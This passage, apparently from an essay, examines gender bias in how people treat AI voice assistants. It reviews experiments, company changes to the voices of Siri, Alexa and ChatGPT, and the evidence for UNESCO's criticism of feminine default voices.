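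This lopsided result refines Clifford Nass's view that listeners hear female voices as helpful and male ones as authoritative. A company may gain credibility by giving a shopping-list assistant a feminine persona, but it could lose credibility by using the same persona in a job that people associate with men. A masculine assistant carries no such penalty. The pattern resembles what many women say about their own careers, though ratings of software cannot show that the two have the same cause.

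### Cooperation and pay

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) studied how people treat machines when they have something to gain or lose. They had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by betraying a partner who cooperates. They described each partner as a human or an AI and varied the gender label. A player may betray because they expect the partner to do the same (distrust) or because they expect the partner to cooperate and want to profit from it (exploitation).

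According to *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), published by LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers works, players exploited partners labelled female and distrusted those labelled male about as much with AI as with humans. They exploited female-labelled partners even more often when the partner was an AI. This is better evidence for the critics than a survey of opinions because it records choices and includes human partners for comparison. A label alone produced the effect, without a sweet voice or a flirtatious script, though the players already had the bias.

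Something similar happens when the AI is in charge. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) ran randomised trials in which a human or AI manager decided who received an award. Participants who did not receive it judged female AI managers especially harshly. This looks like the penalty that Calvin Lai predicted for women who do not behave like assistants, although here it fell on software. The servile persona does not easily explain the result, since a manager gives orders.

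An experiment from the University of Limerick drew wide press coverage in October 2026 because it seemed to show a gender pay gap among machines. In a virtual reality office, 189 people worked with a text chatbot, a desk robot and a human-like assistant, all running on the same language model. The human-like one was either "Johan" or "Johanna". Participants then divided real money between themselves and the assistants. Citing the paper, Tilo (2026) reports in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* that both women and men gave Johanna significantly less than Johan. They did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the two or credited them for the work.

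Press reports disagree about the size of the gap. Tilo writes that Johanna received 10.25 per cent less than Johan, while Bhutia, in *AI Gender Bias*, writes that Johan received 10.25 per cent more. Loupia (2026), in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d’argent en moins*, reports that 93 people worked with Johan and 96 with Johanna, and that Johanna received on average 42 centimes less from a pot of four Swiss francs. If 42 centimes were 10.25 per cent of Johan's pay, Johan would have received about 4.10 francs, more than the pot contained. The percentage therefore seems to be a share of the pot, which would make the gap relative to Johan's pay larger than the headlines suggest.

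The cause of the gap is less clear. Participants also rated Johanna as less human-like than Johan, and they gave both human-like assistants more than the desk robot. An avatar that looked or moved a little less convincingly might therefore have received less whatever its gender. But people may have seen Johanna as less human because the avatar was female, in which case the rating is part of the bias. An experiment with a range of male and female avatars could separate these explanations, which is not possible with only one avatar of each gender.

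The interviews may matter more for designers than the pay gap does. Bhutia reports that participants said they did not care about an assistant's gender and preferred one that was clearly non-human, but their money went disproportionately to human-like and male assistants. UNESCO wanted companies to find out whether consumers would accept a machine gender, but asking them will not be enough if their choices differ this much from what they say.

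An earlier interview study in Switzerland also used a virtual office with human-like assistants called Johan and Johanna. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025), white-collar workers tended to greet these assistants and say "please" and "thank you", but gave the desk robot blunter commands such as "tell me". This greater politeness towards the human-like assistants complicates Safiya Noble's fear that a woman's voice on a device would teach people to order women about. However, the study compared human-like assistants with robotic ones, not female with male, so it does not show whether workers were less polite to Johanna than to Johan.

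### Effects on women

These experiments on how people respond to machines provide fairly good evidence that users apply gender stereotypes to software, sometimes to the disadvantage of the "female" version. UNESCO's main claim is that the software affects attitudes toward women, and evidence of a bias that people had before they used the software cannot confirm that. Abercrombie and colleagues repeat the claim as a reason for their research, but counting pronouns does not test it.

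Others still treat the claim as settled. InsideHook's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* quotes Ramona Vijeyarasa, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, who writes that feminine defaults have "real-world consequences, normalising gendered subordination and risking abuse". She cites a finding that up to half of exchanges between people and machines were verbally abusive. Even if that finding is right, it covers only abuse of machines. Such abuse could spread to women, or it could stay confined to machines, as it did with Maines's father-in-law, who cursed only at machinery.

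A closer test would measure how people treat humans after using an assistant. Two online experiments did this by having people delegate a search to a virtual assistant or a human. They found only mild spillover, mainly that participants chose male humans less often after a male assistant performed poorly. The same could presumably happen with a bad female assistant, which gives some support to one of UNESCO's lesser worries, that users will hear a machine's mistakes as a woman's. But the main effect was on men and resulted from poor performance rather than servility. Neither experiment tested the effects of living with Alexa for years.

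The most direct harm to real people comes from the assistant's name. Abercrombie and colleagues note that people named Alexa report sexist abuse and harassment because they share a name with Amazon's product. These personal reports do not show how common the problem is, but the harm they describe does not depend on unconscious associations, because the abusers make the connection themselves when they use the name. Amazon could have avoided this harm by choosing a name that nobody has, whatever voice it gave the assistant.

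## What companies changed, and whether it answers the criticism

### Siri without a default voice

Apple came closest to doing what UNESCO had asked. On 31 March 2021 it released a test version of iOS 14.5, the iPhone's operating system, in which Siri no longer defaulted to a female voice in American English. People setting up the assistant had to choose among four voices, two male and two female, according to The Conversation. Apple also replaced the labels "male" and "female" with numbers. The voice Americans already knew as Siri became Voice 4, according to AppleInsider's *Siri gets two new voices, user choice at setup in iOS 14.5*.

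When the finished update came out on 26 April, Apple (2021) announced that Siri "no longer has a default voice" and presented this as part of a "long-standing commitment to diversity and inclusion". The announcement does not mention UNESCO or the complaint that assistants present women as servants.

Abercrombie and colleagues nevertheless write that Apple made the change "following a recommendation" in the UNESCO report. The change did come after the report, and the new set-up closely matches what UNESCO recommended. But their source is a TechCrunch news article, and Apple's own statements do not show that the report caused the change. The Conversation says only that the move "could be interpreted as a response to the backlash". People had been criticising Siri's voice since 2011, so even if Apple was giving way to critics, UNESCO may not have been the decisive one.

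Apple may also not have meant much by the old defaults. The technology writer Gruber (2021) suspected that the company chose the best-sounding voice as each country's default, which could explain why the British Siri was male. The timing fits, because the new voices came with more natural synthetic speech, and a company with several good voices has less need to favour one. Still, this is a guess, and Amazon and Microsoft gave quite different reasons for their female voices.

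The change probably reached people slowly. It applied to those setting up a new device, according to ABC 17 News' *Apple will no longer make Siri's voice female by default*, so people who already had a female Siri would have kept it unless they changed the voice in the settings.

### Male voices and new labels

Alexa was the last of the major assistants to get a male voice, in 2021. Amazon labelled it "new" and the female voice "original", according to iClarified's *Alexa Gets a Male Voice, New Wake Word*. The labels avoid the words "male" and "female" but still mark the woman's voice as the real Alexa. Owners could also start calling the device "Ziggy", according to Reviewed's *How to enable Alexa's new voice and wake word Ziggy*, or use another alternative such as "Computer". These options do little for women named Alexa, because the product kept its name.

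Google named its voices after colours, and GearBrain's *Apple’s Siri voice assistant is no longer female by default (or male)* called them "gender-neutral options". But a voice called "red" can still sound female. Abercrombie and colleagues still described Google Assistant's default in 2021 as a human female voice.

The companies had also begun to deny that their assistants had a gender. When Abercrombie and colleagues asked the assistants about their gender in April 2021, Alexa answered, "As an AI, I don't have a gender", and Siri said it was "gender-less, like cacti and certain species of fish". Apple told developers not to use gendered pronouns for Siri. Amazon denied in its branding guidelines that Alexa had a gender identity, but called Alexa "she" in the same passage.

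### Q and Siri's fifth voice

Q, the gender-ambiguous voice that UNESCO thought showed some promise, came out in March 2019 as a demonstration. Its makers included Virtue, an agency owned by the media company Vice, the organisers of Copenhagen Pride, the sound designers ThirtySoundsGood, and the linguist Anna Jørgensen of the University of Copenhagen. Julie Carpenter, who studies how people interact with technology, was the research adviser.

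Carpenter's *Project Q* explains that the team first recorded six people who identified as male, female, transgender or nonbinary, and tried to blend their voices into one. (Dezeen's *Q is the world's first gender-neutral voice technology* counts five voices.) Testers preferred a single human voice that engineers had altered to a pitch between 145 and 175 hertz (vibrations per second), which is roughly where the pitches of men's and women's speech meet.

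More than 4,600 people rated the voices on a scale from 1 (male) to 5 (female). Half could not tell Q's gender, and the rest split evenly between male and female. How well Q succeeded depends on the definition of "gender-ambiguous". *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) offers two definitions. Either a single listener cannot classify the voice with certainty, or listeners across a large group are equally likely to hear it as male or female. Q met the second definition, but so would a voice that half the public confidently heard as a man and the other half as a woman. Only half of Q's listeners found it ambiguous in the first sense, which is the one that matters for breaking the link between "woman" and "assistant".

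Sources also disagree about who the listeners were. Carpenter writes that they were people aged 25 to 40 in Denmark, the UK and Venezuela who identified as nonbinary. Dezeen and the It's Nice That article *Q is the world’s first genderless voice* describe a Europe-wide survey. If Carpenter is right, the result may not apply to the general public, since nonbinary people may be readier to hear a voice as neither male nor female.

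Q was not part of a working assistant when it was released. Virtue and Vice gave away the sound files, but Carpenter calls the project a "proof-of-concept initiative" and names no product that adopted the voice. Five years later, Blakemore described gender-free voices as "still underused" despite several proposals.

Apple has offered something similar since 2022, when it added a fifth American Siri voice. Users saw it as "Voice 5", but its file was named "Quinn", according to Silicon Republic's *Apple’s latest iOS beta gives Siri a new LGBTQ+ voice* (2022). Listeners reported that it sounded gender-neutral. Apple said that a member of the LGBTQ+ community had recorded it, but that doesn't show how the voice sounds, since a gay man or a lesbian may have a conventional voice. *Apple Will Introduce a Gender Neutral Siri Voice in iOS Update* (2022) treats Quinn as part of a wider effort to diversify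 Siri's voices, because Black actors had recorded the two that Apple added in 2021.

Quinn and Q are meant to represent nonbinary people. Carpenter argues that leaving nonbinary voices out of mainstream products is a "form of symbolic erasure". UNESCO instead wanted a voice that would stop machines from representing women as servants. The two aims can conflict. If Calvin Lai is right that repeated pairings build stereotypes, an obedient assistant that listeners recognise as nonbinary would link nonbinary people with obedience. UNESCO's machine gender avoids this problem, at least in theory, because it would sound recognisably non-human.

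### What listeners hear

The best-known test of trust in a gender-ambiguous voice is a 2021 experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, *Female by Default?*. Its 234 participants booked a flight or answered a financial survey with the help of assistants whose voices differed in gender and pitch. The researchers found no significant difference in trust between the ambiguous voice and the male and female ones. They took this as a sign that companies could use ambiguous voices commercially.

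But Naim Zierau, one of the researchers, told Blakemore that participants consistently gave the voice a gender, even though they could answer that they were undecided. The result on trust therefore suggests that a company would not lose much trust by switching to an ambiguous voice, but it cannot show how people would treat an assistant they heard as neither male nor female. Abercrombie and colleagues cite earlier research by Selina Sutton which also found that listeners gave ambiguous voices a gender, and add that a genderless voice is redundant if the rest of the design suggests one.

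This fits poorly with the Q survey, in which half the listeners could not decide on the voice's gender. The two studies used different voices and perhaps different kinds of listeners. Both also asked directly about gender, which users at home rarely have reason to think about. People may be more hesitant when they have to give an opinion than when they simply start saying "she".

Mahmood and Huang found another difficulty with the ambiguous voice in their shopping experiment. Participants placed it between the masculine and feminine voices, as intended, but also thought it more robotic than either. UNESCO might see this as an advantage, since a machine gender should not pass for a person, but it is a defect for a company that advertises natural conversation. A better synthetic voice might sound less robotic.

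Little other research exists to settle the matter. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) examined 117 papers and listed gender among the under-researched topics. Only one of the papers focused on trans or nonbinary participants, the group that Q's makers most wanted to include.

### The voices on offer in late 2026

Apple and Amazon have both rebuilt their assistants around newer AI models, and they have treated the voices differently:

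| | Siri (iOS 27) | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Seven American and four British, besides other accents | Eight: four feminine, four masculine |
| Labels | No gender labels in Apple's instructions | Gender plus a mood, such as "Feminine 2, relaxed" |
| First voice | Chosen by the user at set-up, under the 2021 policy | Female by default |
| Other settings | Pace and expressivity on newer devices | Four personality styles |

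The numbers for Siri come from MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026). Owners pick a voice from lists headed "Variations" and "Voices", according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice* describes Siri as "more robotic and neutral" when the expressivity slider is turned down. This setting is about the closest a mainstream phone comes to offering a machine gender, but it changes how much emotion the voice conveys, so a female voice is still female when turned down.

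UNESCO had warned against tags such as "cheerful", but Amazon's Alexa+ now has "Feminine 1, upbeat", which a newspaper column carried by ArcaMax identifies as the apparent new default. The other feminine voices are labelled "relaxed", "inviting" and "grounded". Amazon offers as many masculine voices as feminine ones, but its *Change Alexa's Voice* describes owners switching afterwards, by asking the device or using the app.

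In 2026 Amazon also introduced four personality styles for Alexa, called Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Amazon describes Sweet as "your biggest cheerleader", while Sassy uses sarcasm and censored swearing. Amazon says the styles alter Alexa's tone "without changing her capabilities". Strengers had asked for new personalities as well as new voices, and Brief does drop the small talk and encouragement that she and Kennedy count as emotional work. Sassy is harder to see as progress, because UNESCO had already objected to a sassy Siri and an Alexa that is rude at the customer's request is still doing what the customer wants.

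ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which is replacing Google Assistant, do not have women's names, and both began with several voices. OpenAI launched spoken conversation in ChatGPT in 2023 with five voices, including Breeze and Juniper. Google named the voices of Gemini Live, launched in 2024, after stars and constellations. If names influence whether people say "she" as much as the comparison of Siri with Google Assistant suggested, people should feminise these products less than Siri and Alexa, even when the voice is a woman's.

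The main dispute over ChatGPT's voices concerned one called Sky. In May 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson said Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her own voice, and that she had turned down a request from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to voice the product. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress and had not intended a resemblance, but withdrew Sky. The dispute was about a performer's consent, but it is relevant to the feminist criticism because Johansson had played the assistant in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his software, and Altman had posted the single word "her" on the day OpenAI demonstrated its new voice mode. Although ChatGPT offered a neutral menu of voices, Altman still promoted it by alluding to this familiar fantasy.

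### Siri as a test of the remedies

Siri now does almost everything UNESCO requested on defaults. The Conversation accepts that this weakens the immediate association of Siri with women, which is the mechanism that most concerned West and colleagues. It is unknown whether the association has actually weakened, because Abercrombie and colleagues collected the posts for their pronoun count in March 2021, before the finished update came out. Repeating their count on posts from 2026 would be an easy way to test UNESCO's first product recommendation.

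For Strengers and Kennedy, the update leaves most of the problem in place. Apple rebuilt the assistant but kept the name "Siri", which is a Scandinavian woman's name. Siri also does more than it used to. Apple (2026) suggests that a user who has to bring a dish to a friend's potluck can ask Siri for ideas and save the recipe. Siri can also draft messages in the tone the user normally takes with each recipient. Remembering what to bring and keeping up with friends are much closer to wifework than the alarms and weather forecasts of 2011. Siri is still an "assistant" that responds when called, and users can now adjust its delivery until it is "just right".

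The Conversation argues that changing Siri's voice or name would not fix its answers, which depend on language models and search results with biases of their own. In 2021, asking Siri for pictures of a captain or a programmer still brought up a series of men. Apple had also written internal guidelines in 2018 telling developers to have Siri deflect questions about feminism, which it could do just as well in a male voice.

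No product could fully answer some of this criticism. An assistant that refused to help with a potluck would be no use to the women who now plan such events themselves. Apple could, however, rename Siri and let it give plain answers to questions about feminism without making it less useful.

### Customers' taste and freedom of choice

The companies argue that people differ and should have the assistant they like. Apple said of Quinn that it wanted Siri to "feel as personalized as possible", and Amazon says much the same about its personality styles. This is a serious argument, and UNESCO partly accepts it in its recommendation on defaults. A menu also gives people who dislike the usual voice an alternative, without taking that voice away from people who like it. Some listeners may have practical reasons for their choice. Blakemore reports a study in which participants trusted a female voice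 more for advice on medication.

But the argument supports letting customers choose a voice better than it supports a female default. If customers know what they like, Amazon could ask them at set-up, as Apple does. A feminine default makes sense if most people would choose a feminine voice anyway, but the survey evidence on that is mixed. The 2020 survey that Blakemore cites suggests that they would. In another survey from the same year, which Abercrombie and colleagues cite, a majority said they would prefer a robotic or gender-neutral voice. That survey asked about a hypothetical voice, though, and people may like the idea of one more than they would like using it.

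Some of the apparent preference for female assistants may be a preference for the voice that came with the device. When Alexa+ arrived with a faster, perkier voice, most of the people the ArcaMax columnist spoke to wanted the old one back. Both voices are feminine, so they missed the old one because they were used to it, not because of its gender.

Apple is in the best position to find out whether people prefer a woman's voice, because its set-up screen asks them to choose a voice without offering a default. The company gave no figures for their choices in its 2021 or 2026 announcement. The most useful comparison would be between the United States, where Siri had been female by default, and the United Kingdom, where it had been male. If first-time owners in both countries mostly chose a woman's voice, that would be good evidence of a real preference. If long-standing users mostly kept a woman's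 voice in the United States and a man's in the United Kingdom, habit would be the better explanation, and the old defaults would have helped create the preference that companies used to justify them.
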